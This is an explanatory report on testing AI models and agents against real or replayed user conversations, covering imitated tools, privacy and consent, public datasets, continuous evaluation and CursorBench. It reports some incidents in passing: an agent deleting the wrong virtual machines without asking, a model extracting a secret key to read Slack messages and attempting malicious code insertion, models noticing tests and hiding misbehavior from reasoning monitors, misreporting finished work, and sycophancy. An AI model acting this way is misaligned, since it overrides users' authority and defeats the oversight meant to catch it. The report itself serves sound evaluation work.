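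The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release and found no new kind of misbehavior. They had calculated in advance how common a new kind would have to be for the search to find it. They assumed that the search would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. With a 5% risk of missing any of them, the threshold was 2.86 cases per 100,000 replies. A behavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample, so it would be very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times. But the assumption that ten examples are enough is largely untested, and if the search needs 50, the threshold is much higher.

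In its shorter account, OpenAI gives a different limit and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The two figures apply to different tasks. A few cases are enough to measure a known behavior, though imprecisely, because the judge is already looking for it.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes or reasons that it is being tested. This is a problem for safety tests because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Replaying past conversations should reduce evaluation awareness, since real people wrote the prompts for their own purposes rather than to test a model.

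Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that this was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another searched for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

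| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues in the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

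The conventional tests included scheming scenarios, programming benchmarks and a mathematics competition, but not Challenging Prompts, which are also real messages and might look equally natural. The comparison therefore shows an advantage of real prompts over artificial ones, but not that randomly sampled real prompts are harder to recognize as tests than difficult ones.

Awareness was slightly lower in the replays than in real use, which is odd if a replay contains extra clues. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen more often in live use than in a replay without imitated tools.

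### Imitating the tools of an agent

An agent is much harder to replay than a chatbot. One coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, contact other services or run programs. The services have changed since the original session, and giving an unreleased agent access to the live ones could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model write the result each tool would have returned.

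The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.4 had been the agent in the original sessions, GPT-5.5 took its place in the replay, and another copy of GPT-5.4 imitated the tools. It had four aids, each of which would have a counterpart at the shop:

| Aid | What it supplied | Counterpart at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | The recorded result if the new agent makes the same call, and a guide to similar calls. It also preserves failures, such as a service that was briefly down. | The records the old agent looked up |
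| The project's code as it stood at the time | A place to run commands safely and see the true result | A copy of the order database from that day |
| A collection of past calls and results | Examples of what each tool normally returns | Past lookups and refund confirmations |
| Read-only access to network services | What a live service would probably have answered | The courier's parcel tracking |

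With these aids, the shop's replay could continue when a new agent opens an order that the old one never looked at, because the imitator would find the order in the copied database. If the agent issued a refund, the imitator could write a confirmation without sending any money.

To test realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real and imitated endings of the same session in random order and asked it to pick the real one. A perfect imitation would pass for real half the time. The imitation passed 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and combining them helped more. The researchers had alternated between improving the imitator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds, so the final judge wasn't easy to fool.

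Even so, a judge from the same generation as the imitator may miss the same flaws the imitator does. A forecast depends more on whether the agent misbehaves as often in replay as in real use. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behavior were only just within the margins of error of the real ones. This result supports the method better than the 49.5% does, though wide margins would make the test easier to pass.

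### Forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI has since used replays of its employees' coding sessions in system cards. From these replays, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often than GPT-5.5 take actions that users would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI rates such actions as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. When OpenAI monitored real internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw increases of similar size. In one real session, an employee authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it wiped three others without asking.

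This is a success for the method on real agents, but it wasn't a pure forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. One of the main attractions of deployment simulation is that anyone can compare the forecast with the result, but this requires developers to keep their measurements comparable between releases.

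OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the results of replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for behavior at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but with so few flags the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but searches for passwords and other credentials became more common. In one flagged replay, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

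Evaluation awareness complicates the comparison. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Because the original sessions came from a mixture of models, OpenAI puts more weight on its realism test, in which a judge mistook the imitation for the real transcript 42.6% of the time. But that test measures how well a judge can tell two transcripts apart, not Astra's evaluation awareness. Astra may simply show more evaluation awareness in general, and monitoring its real sessions could show whether it does.

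OpenAI also compared only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, but Astra may have had suspicions it didn't write down. The same system card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than earlier models and is less likely to reveal misbehavior in it. This could also cause OpenAI's monitor to miss misaligned behavior, because the monitor relies partly on that reasoning to identify it.

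### What old conversations leave out

A replay can reveal only failures that its sampled conversations trigger. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. They also recommend keeping tests designed for rare dangers.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind on Astra, using language models to imitate the tools. Astra had to solve difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Few ordinary coding sessions would put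 an agent in that position, so a replay could easily miss the behavior. A drawback of the invented scenario is that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected what Astra did.

New abilities can cause failures that old conversations don't provoke. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Past conversations may contain few tasks that long, because earlier models couldn't have finished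 them.

People can start using an agent differently even if the model's abilities stay the same. If the shop adds a tool for sending replacements, few customers in its old conversations will have expected the agent to send one. News events, holidays and new connections to other services can have similar effects. The GPT-5 models in the study were successive versions of the same product, so the small prompt error between them is weak evidence about a release that changes what people use the product for. Such a release needs a small trial with real users as well as a replay.

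## Who may use real conversations as tests?

OpenAI could replay past ChatGPT conversations because the people who wrote them had settings that allowed it. Those people sometimes wrote about their health, their money or their employer's code, and probably few of them were thinking about tests. Which real prompts a developer can use therefore depends on its own terms, privacy law and what users agree to. These limits also affect which people the test results describe.

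### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves

Both companies treat personal accounts differently from business accounts. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. Opting out covers only new conversations, and Temporary Chats are always excluded from training. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation.

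Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives people on personal plans a similar choice, which also covers their use of Claude Code. It doesn't apply to business plans or the API. OpenAI likewise excludes business and API data by default.

These terms mostly describe training rather than testing, but OpenAI applied the same permission to tests in its study. For business customers who choose to share data, OpenAI explicitly lists measuring quality and informing future evaluations among its uses of that data.

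Retention periods limit how long a conversation can serve as a test. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep de-identified data for up to five years if a user permits model improvement. When a user deletes a chat, the company removes it from storage within 30 days and doesn't train future models on it. The page doesn't mention test suites, but developers may want to rerun a regression test for years, so they should record which conversation each test came from and remove the test if the user deletes the original.

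A company that keeps conversations doesn't always have permission to build tests from them. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a normal storage limit of 30 days for API customers' data, with exceptions. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform, but it does so for safety work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that will instead store this data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

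The online shop is on the business side of this distinction. If it rents a model through an API, its customers' messages don't enter the model developer's tests by default, so the shop has to test on its own logs and take on the legal duties that come with them.

### When testing is a new purpose

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must collect it for a stated purpose. UK law is broadly similar. The shop collected Marta's message about the cracked lunch box to deal with her complaint. If it didn't tell her at the time that it might also use the message for testing, it generally has to get her consent or show that testing is compatible with the original purpose.

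The regulation lists what to consider: how closely the original and new purposes are connected, the person's relationship with the company, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Testing a refund agent privately on refund requests seems fairly close to the original purpose. Publishing the requests as a benchmark would be much harder to justify.

Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but the standard for anonymity is high. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) takes three criteria from draft guidelines by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. No combination of details must be unique to one person, it must be impossible to match the data to records held elsewhere, and the data must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. The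 appendix also borrows the UK regulator's concept of a "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone.

Marta's test case doesn't meet the first two criteria. The developer replaced her name and moved every date by 11 weeks, but few other customers, if any, can have received a refund for a bottle and then, three days later, a second lunch box at a sale price. Anyone with access to the shop's order database could find her. The developer could prevent this by also inventing new products, prices and intervals, as long as her clue still identifies exactly one order.

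### Why free text and code are hard to clean

Software can recognize an email address by its form, but an unusual illness mentioned alongside a job and a home town can identify someone just as well. Language is another obstacle to removing personal details. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published about a million chatbot conversations in *WildChat* after using software to remove names, phone numbers, card numbers and similar details. They name ten languages in which the software did this, but the conversations contain at least 68.

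Code can contain passwords, colleagues' names and trade secrets, and a trade secret has no standard format to search for. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) built tests from SWE-chat, which Baumann and colleagues had already redacted. It still ran another redaction pass, replacing details such as email addresses and deleting raw session logs that developers had saved in their repositories. Redaction also gives less protection when the original log is still public, and SWE-chat's logs were public when its software collected them.

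Kim and colleagues, who built simulated users for SWE-WhatIf, each based on one person's sessions, warn that somebody could also use such a simulator to imitate the real person without that person's knowledge. They told participants which companies' models would process their sessions, deleted the uploads and profiles afterwards, and released neither.

### Releasing patterns instead of conversations

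Anthropic has a tool, first called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. It works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups similar answers.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or users.
4. A larger model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
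5. Another model rates how well each summary protects privacy, so that poor ones can be rejected.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside research teams each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only descriptions of groups of conversations and the number of conversations in each group.

Results like these can help a developer choose the right mix of tests. If the shop learned that 4% of its customers ask about two orders at once, it could write such cases and make them 4% of its tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic employee who described a similar approach to training Claude to refuse less often. Anthropic looked at the topics of real conversations, then hired people and used models to produce new data on those topics. But topics don't show what real users leave out of their messages,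 and those omissions can greatly affect whether an agent succeeds. Dropping small groups also removes rare requests, including some that safety testers most want to find.

The tool can also exaggerate how often things go wrong. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where the agent behaved well. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". The outside researchers could check their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data.

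The privacy protection isn't absolute either. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might get through if several safeguards fail together. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, caused such a leak in a local copy of the system by planting conversations designed to make a summary reveal another user's illness. Knowing only the (invented) user's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they claimed success.

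Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the live system because an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance, and random sampling might exclude the planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers and their acquaintances could know the design beforehand. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the pilot's results, and they identified nobody. This audit is good evidence about attackers who only read the published summaries, but it doesn't address the objection.

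### The people missing from the sample

In their main ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues excluded opted-out users, business accounts, the API, conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats, Codex and OpenAI's own employees. They say their rates best represent the "filtered slice" of use that remained. Anthropic's pilot also excluded business and API customers, and its Claude Code sample included only people who had opted in.

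Collecting more conversations from the same slice doesn't help. Suppose 80% of the shop's customers allow it to test on their messages, and the agent fails on 2% of their requests. If it fails on a share *r* of everyone else's, and both groups write equally often, the overall failure rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × *r*

The overall rate is 2% if the two groups are alike and 3.6% if *r* is 10%. If the shop knows nothing about *r*, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%, even if it has measured the first group perfectly.

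The excluded conversations probably differ from those in the sample. People may choose a Temporary Chat for a subject they find embarrassing or painful, so the sample could undercount conversations about mental health. Someone who uploads a contract gives the model a different task from someone who types a question. Many companies build their agents through the API, so the exclusions also remove much of the use that matters most for testing agents.

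A developer can invite some of the missing customers to share data, though those who accept may not be typical. It could also let a business replay its own conversations on its own systems and report only the number of failures. The developer would then learn about that business's users without seeing what they wrote.

### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Academics, regulators and other outsiders usually can't see even the filtered subset. WildChat is a well-known public alternative. To collect it, Zhao and colleagues offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. Users had to accept a data collection agreement and then confirm separately that their data could be published or shared.

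Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. Ten percent of user messages triggered at least one of two automated toxicity filters, and most of the toxic messages were sexual. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing and only 7% with a request about coding. A newer version runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in traffic late in that period, so the most recent conversations may not represent normal use well.

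OpenAI could check how well WildChat works because it also had the private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT use. The rates differed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. WildChat replays are therefore useful for spotting large risks but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

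Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the judge couldn't see it, the average error for deception and similar behaviors rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase wasn't statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. When tested with WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations were years older than the model. But for six behaviors that the researchers link to agents, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work, they report prediction errors about 37 times larger than for the other behaviors.

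The figure of 37 is hard to interpret because the same post gives an average error of 3.6 across misalignment categories, which is too low if both numbers are ordinary averages of the same errors. A few very large errors may account for most of the 37. A separate statistical score was also significantly worse for these six behaviors, so the weakness seems real. Since the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent sessions than Codex, the comparison doesn't show how well WildChat would work for a true coding agent.

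### Why a synthetic test gave almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies to 10,000 prompts from 15 models by four developers, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception or resisting oversight. Both methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

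This is surprising, because WildChat consists largely of short, ordinary chats, and 3% of the sample was a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking isolates the dangerous behavior.

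The two sets of scores may also agree partly because they show a similar trend across release dates. Even quite different tests will rank models alike if newer models do better on both. The researchers also had to infer some of Petri's model names from release dates. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was another OpenAI model, so the similar ranking can't rule out a shared bias towards OpenAI's models.

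### Newer collections of agent sessions

Several public collections now contain agent sessions, which WildChat lacks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from two of them. Wu and colleagues used a third, DataClaw, for SWE-Together.

| Collection | How the sessions became public | Known or likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Developers turned on a logging tool and put the logs in public repositories | Early users of one tool, and few abandoned sessions |
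| SpecStory histories | Developers saved their chats in public repositories, and researchers found them by searching GitHub | People who publish their chats, knowingly or not |
| DataClaw | Developers donated their sessions | People willing to donate |

Consent is weakest for the SpecStory histories, because saving a file in a public repository isn't the same as agreeing to take part in research. An open licence doesn't guarantee consent either. SWE-chat's licence lets others build on the collection if they credit it, but a colleague named in somebody's code never agreed to be included.

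These collections can also change quickly. Between April and September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59% over the same releases. The agents may have improved, or the new contributors may work differently.

Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to compare public collections of conversations, shared with users' consent, with their own private data, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Without such a comparison for agent sessions, outsiders can use these collections to find failures but can't tell how common those failures are among people who keep their work private.

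## How is the test suite kept current after launch?

Once the shop's agent is open to all customers, the test suite starts to go out of date because customers bring new requests and the shop adds tools and rules. The shop also has a steady supply of real sessions to draw new tests from. Developers therefore treat testing as a cycle, often called *continuous evaluation*. They record sessions, choose some to read, name and count the failures, and turn the important ones into test cases. Then they fix the agent, rerun the whole suite, release the new version gradually and monitor how it performs.

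### Recording sessions and choosing which to read

*Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how this works at Zapier, whose customers build agents to automate business tasks. Zapier records tool calls, their errors and any processing before and after the model's replies in the same format the running software uses, so a developer can load a record straight into a test and reuse the tool results, as Chronicle does.

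Nobody can read every session. The guide at hamel.dev suggests reading at least 100 new sessions every two to four weeks and 10 to 20 a week in between, with an extra review after any incident or jump in complaints.

Complaints are an obvious source of new tests, but few people click a thumbs-down button. Zapier got more responses by asking "Did this run do what you expected?" just after an agent finished. It also looks for signs of trouble in users' behavior, such as rephrasing a request or cursing at the agent. Wilinski and Balocco suggest reading the last sessions of customers who left in the past week. Zapier also has a language model collect users' frustrations into a weekly report, though the team had to do a lot of tinkering before the model could recognize what counted as frustration in their product.

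All these signals miss failures that users don't notice or don't mind, so the guide recommends including some randomly chosen sessions in every batch.

The reader writes a short note on the first thing that went wrong in each session, since later errors often follow from it. The notes should cover anything that makes the product less useful, including missing features, but the reader should look for causes later. The reader then groups similar notes into kinds of failure and counts them. A language model can help find more examples, but the guide advises people to annotate at least 30 sessions themselves first, because a model's early guesses can bias their judgment. They can stop reviewing sessions when they no longer find new kinds of failure.

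### One failure at the shop, from log to release

Suppose the shop's agent handles 6,000 conversations in the first half of October. Software flags 250 in which the customer repeated a request, complained or left midway. Staff read 40 of the flagged conversations and another 60 chosen at random from all 6,000.

Five of the 40 flagged conversations have the same fault. In one, a customer received a cracked lunch box on 1 September. The agent sent a replacement, which arrived on 29 September and was cracked too. On 6 October she asked for her money back. The agent counted 35 days from the first delivery and refused under the 30-day rule. She asked again in different words, got the same answer and left. The test suite had no case like this because the shop wrote most of it before the agent could send replacements.

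Staff chose those 40 conversations for signs of trouble, so the five failures among them don't show how often this happens overall. Now that staff have identified the failure, they can search for it with code. They find 48 refusals on orders with a replacement and judge 41 of them wrong, which is about 0.7% of all conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 60 conversations would contain no example about two times in three. The sample in this batch contains none, but it does include an undeserved refund that nobody had complained about.

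The shop's rule says "within 30 days of delivery" without saying which delivery. The shop decides that each item's 30 days start when that item arrives, adds this to the rules the agent reads, and writes three test cases:

| Customer's request | Relevant delivery | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| On 6 October, a refund for the cracked replacement lunch box | 29 September | Refund £18 |
| On 6 October, a refund for a chipped mug from the original order | 1 September | Refuse |
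| On 5 November, a refund for the cracked replacement lunch box | 29 September | Refuse |

The developer first tells the agent to count from the latest delivery on an order. The agent now passes the first case but fails the second, because it refunds the mug too. If the shop had tested only the original complaint, it would have released a version that makes refunds it shouldn't. The developer instead changes the order lookup to show a delivery date for each item. The agent then passes all three cases, with no new failures in the rest of the suite.

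In Zapier's example of a gradual release, 5% of traffic goes to the new version. For the shop, that would be 300 conversations in two weeks. The old version would wrongly refuse about two customers in that many conversations, with a 13% chance of wrongly refusing none. Two weeks without a wrong refusal would be weak evidence that the fix worked, although the small release could still reveal a serious new fault before it reached everybody. The shop gets better evidence by repeating its search of the logs after the full release. If wrong refusals fall from 41 to two or three, the fix has probably worked.

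### When to run, repair or retire a test

Once the agent passes the lunch-box case reliably, the case becomes a regression test. Zapier was experimenting with a separate pool of capability tests, such as one that checks whether an agent can complete 200 tool calls in a row without a mistake.

Anthropic wants regression suites to have a pass rate near 100%, while the hamel.dev guide says that a test everything passes should run less often or be retired. The main difference is that the guide is concerned with cost. It suggests weighing the price of a test against how often it still finds failures and how much harm those failures would do. Applied to the shop, its examples lead to a schedule like this:

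| Test | Current results | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks that the right refund exists | All pass | On every change, because it costs almost nothing |
| A cheap model judge checks for promises the rules don't allow | Some fail | Nightly |
| An expensive judge checks whether the agent revealed another customer's details | All pass | Before every release, because a failure would be serious |
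| An expensive judge checks the agent's tone | All pass | Every two weeks, or never |

Running tests on every change is easier than deciding what to do with the results. In *Building an internal agent*, a developer describes tests that run automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a company's agent. The results are informative when every test passes or every test fails, but in most runs some pass and others fail, so the company doesn't let the tests block a change. The developer reluctantly considers accepting a change if each failed test passes at least once in three tries.

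Passing a case when the agent succeeds at least once in three tries would miss many large drops in reliability. An agent whose success rate on a case falls from 95% to 60% would still pass 94% of the time. It is safer to run each important case several times with both the current and the proposed version, and block the change if the pass rate clearly falls.

Some tests need repair because they record how an old model worked. Zapier found that models its team considered stronger scored worse on its internal tests. Many of these tests only checked the agent's next step against one taken from the existing model's sessions, so a new model could fail by taking a different valid route. Zapier still uses such tests to reproduce particular bugs, but it compares models by letting them finish the task and grading the whole run.

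A test should also be removed if models have seen its answer. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model the company tested could reproduce either the original bug fix or exact details of the problem for some of the benchmark's tasks.

Adding or removing tests makes new scores less comparable with old ones. The shop can number the versions of its suite and, whenever it changes the suite, run the current agent on the old and new versions to see how much of a change in score comes from the tests. The hamel.dev guide recommends tracking progress over several years with business measures, such as how many customers leave.

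After trying several arrangements, Anthropic settled on a dedicated team that maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the test cases and run them. A small shop could give the software to one developer and let one experienced support employee decide what counts as a good answer. The guide reports that finding failures and testing take up 60–80% of its authors' development time, so the shop should expect more than an occasional afternoon's work.

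### Keeping some cases out of the developers' sight

A developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a suite will eventually fit it to those particular cases, even without trying to cheat. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions on 100 test cases, and each version has an 80% chance of passing each case. The best of the 20 will score about 87% by luck alone. On 100 new cases, that version will score about 80%.

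The remedy is a *held-out set* of test cases, which developers don't read or use to choose between versions. They run it rarely, perhaps once before each release. In the lunch-box example, the shop could build its visible test cases from a few of the 41 wrong refusals and hold out 15 others. If the new version passes the visible cases but fails many of the 15, the developer has probably fixed how the agent handles particular wordings and missed the general problem.

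A held-out set also becomes less useful over time. Each time developers reject a version because of its held-out score, they fit the product slightly to that set, and after many rounds it is no better a test than the visible set. The team can then move the old cases into the regression suite and hold out newer sessions.

### CursorBench

CursorBench, the internal test suite for Cursor's coding agent, is one of the best-documented examples of a suite that changes with the product's users. According to Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, the company finds test cases with Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. This gives Cursor both a real prompt and a solution that a programmer accepted.

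The sessions come from Cursor's own engineers. Many involve the company's private code, which is less likely to be in other companies' training data. Cursor renews the suite every few months, much as Meta periodically rebuilds Harvest. By version 3, the typical problem involved roughly twice as many lines of code and files as in the first version. Some problems now require the agent to investigate logs from live systems or run long experiments.

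The prompts have stayed short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor as a customer, describes one that consists of an error report and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, which tests whether the model will challenge them. Cursor uses agents to grade the results.

Cursor publishes the scores and a list of changes, but not the tasks. The table shows what each version added and how four models scored at their highest listed effort setting. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

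| Version | Kinds of task added | Composer 2.5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Editing and restructuring code, fixing bugs | | | | |
| 3.1 | Understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning, reviewing code | 63.2% | 61.2% | | |
| 3.2 | Following instructions, advanced tool use | 56.1% | 61.5% | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| 4.0 | Long tasks, including investigating problems, managing jobs and keeping to a design | 27.7% | 34.1% | 46.6% | 41.4% |

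Composer 2.5's score fell by more than half between CursorBench 3.1 and 4.0, so a score means little without the version number. The order of the models also changed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Elon Musk promoted Grok 4.6's first place on version 3.2. On version 4.0, Grok 4.6 is five points behind Opus 5. Its earlier lead of 0.8 points may have been luck. Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful, but its leaderboards don't show the number of tasks or margins of error.

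### Comparing CursorBench with live use

Cursor also tests changes on live traffic. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures of whether the agent did a good job. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next messages. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent has probably succeeded, but if the user pastes in an error report, it probably hasn't.

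Both measures can mislead, because a programmer may keep bad code that nobody has checked or delete good code because the plan changed. They are more useful for comparing two versions, as long as such cases affect both equally. In one comparison, Cursor found that a more expensive model for summarizing long conversations made almost no difference to quality, and dropped the idea.

Cursor relies on alarms to catch faults in the software around the model. It treats every tool error of an unknown type as a bug. Other errors, such as a model trying to open a file that doesn't exist, are normal in small numbers, so they set off an alarm only when they become much more common than usual for that tool and model. An agent also searches the logs every week for new problems and files reports on them.

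Jain writes that CursorBench's model rankings agree with these live measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. Such agreement is the main thing to look for in an offline test suite, and the claim is plausible for tasks taken from Cursor's own product. But Jain doesn't list the measures used in the comparison, and outsiders can't repeat it without the tasks or the live data.

### Can a company that sells models run the test?

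Cursor has an interest in the results. Digital Applied's *CursorBench v3.1* (2026) objects that Cursor builds, runs and scores the test itself, and notes that the ranking site BenchLM leaves CursorBench out of its formula for this reason. The research group Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent check.

The evidence is mixed on whether CursorBench favors Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. However, the change from CursorBench 3.1 to 3.2 hurt Composer 2.5 more than any other model that appears on both leaderboards, and a company rigging its test would be unlikely to make such a change.

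Composer's seven-point drop could still mean that Cursor had tuned the model to the older kinds of task, perhaps unintentionally. Composer may also be weak at following instructions and using tools, the two abilities that version 3.2 added to the test suite. A held-out set of the older kinds of task could distinguish between these explanations, but Cursor hasn't published results from one.

The evidence of a problem is firmer for Grok 4.5, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left CursorBench out of the launch results and later added a warning to the model's 66.7% score on the version 3.2 leaderboard. It says it has removed the code from the training data for future models. Using private code protects a test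 from other companies' models, but that code is most likely to leak into models the owner helps train.

Cursor checks some surprising results. When Claude Fable 5 scored unusually well, the team suspected cheating, read its transcripts on the hardest tasks, and concluded that it had solved problems that earlier models couldn't. A private suite with this kind of checking is probably better than any public benchmark for deciding which models Cursor should offer. A customer choosing between Composer and a rival should treat the scores as evidence from the seller and try both models on its own work.

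### When the tests pass and users suffer

OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 did well in a live comparison, which according to Interconnects measured how long people used the model and how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favor agreeable replies. The people being flattered were in effect grading the model, so a larger live test would probably have produced the same wrong result with more confidence.

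Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and live comparison over its expert testers' doubts. That is easier to see in hindsight, since testers often have vague doubts about models that turn out to be fine. OpenAI's remedies give such doubts more weight. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a summary of the company's account, problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a release even if the measurements look good. OpenAI also planned to let volunteer users test models early and to improve its offline and live tests.

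Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 had a different cause. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three bugs in the systems that run its models made some replies worse. Users began complaining in early August, but the company couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

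The evaluations had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a run could still pass. According to a passage Willison quotes, privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live systems.

Faults like these can affect a shop that rents its model even if the shop has changed nothing, so it should rerun some regression tests on the live agent every night, using test accounts. But if a fault affects one reply in 100, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in any of 50 single-reply tests on a given night.

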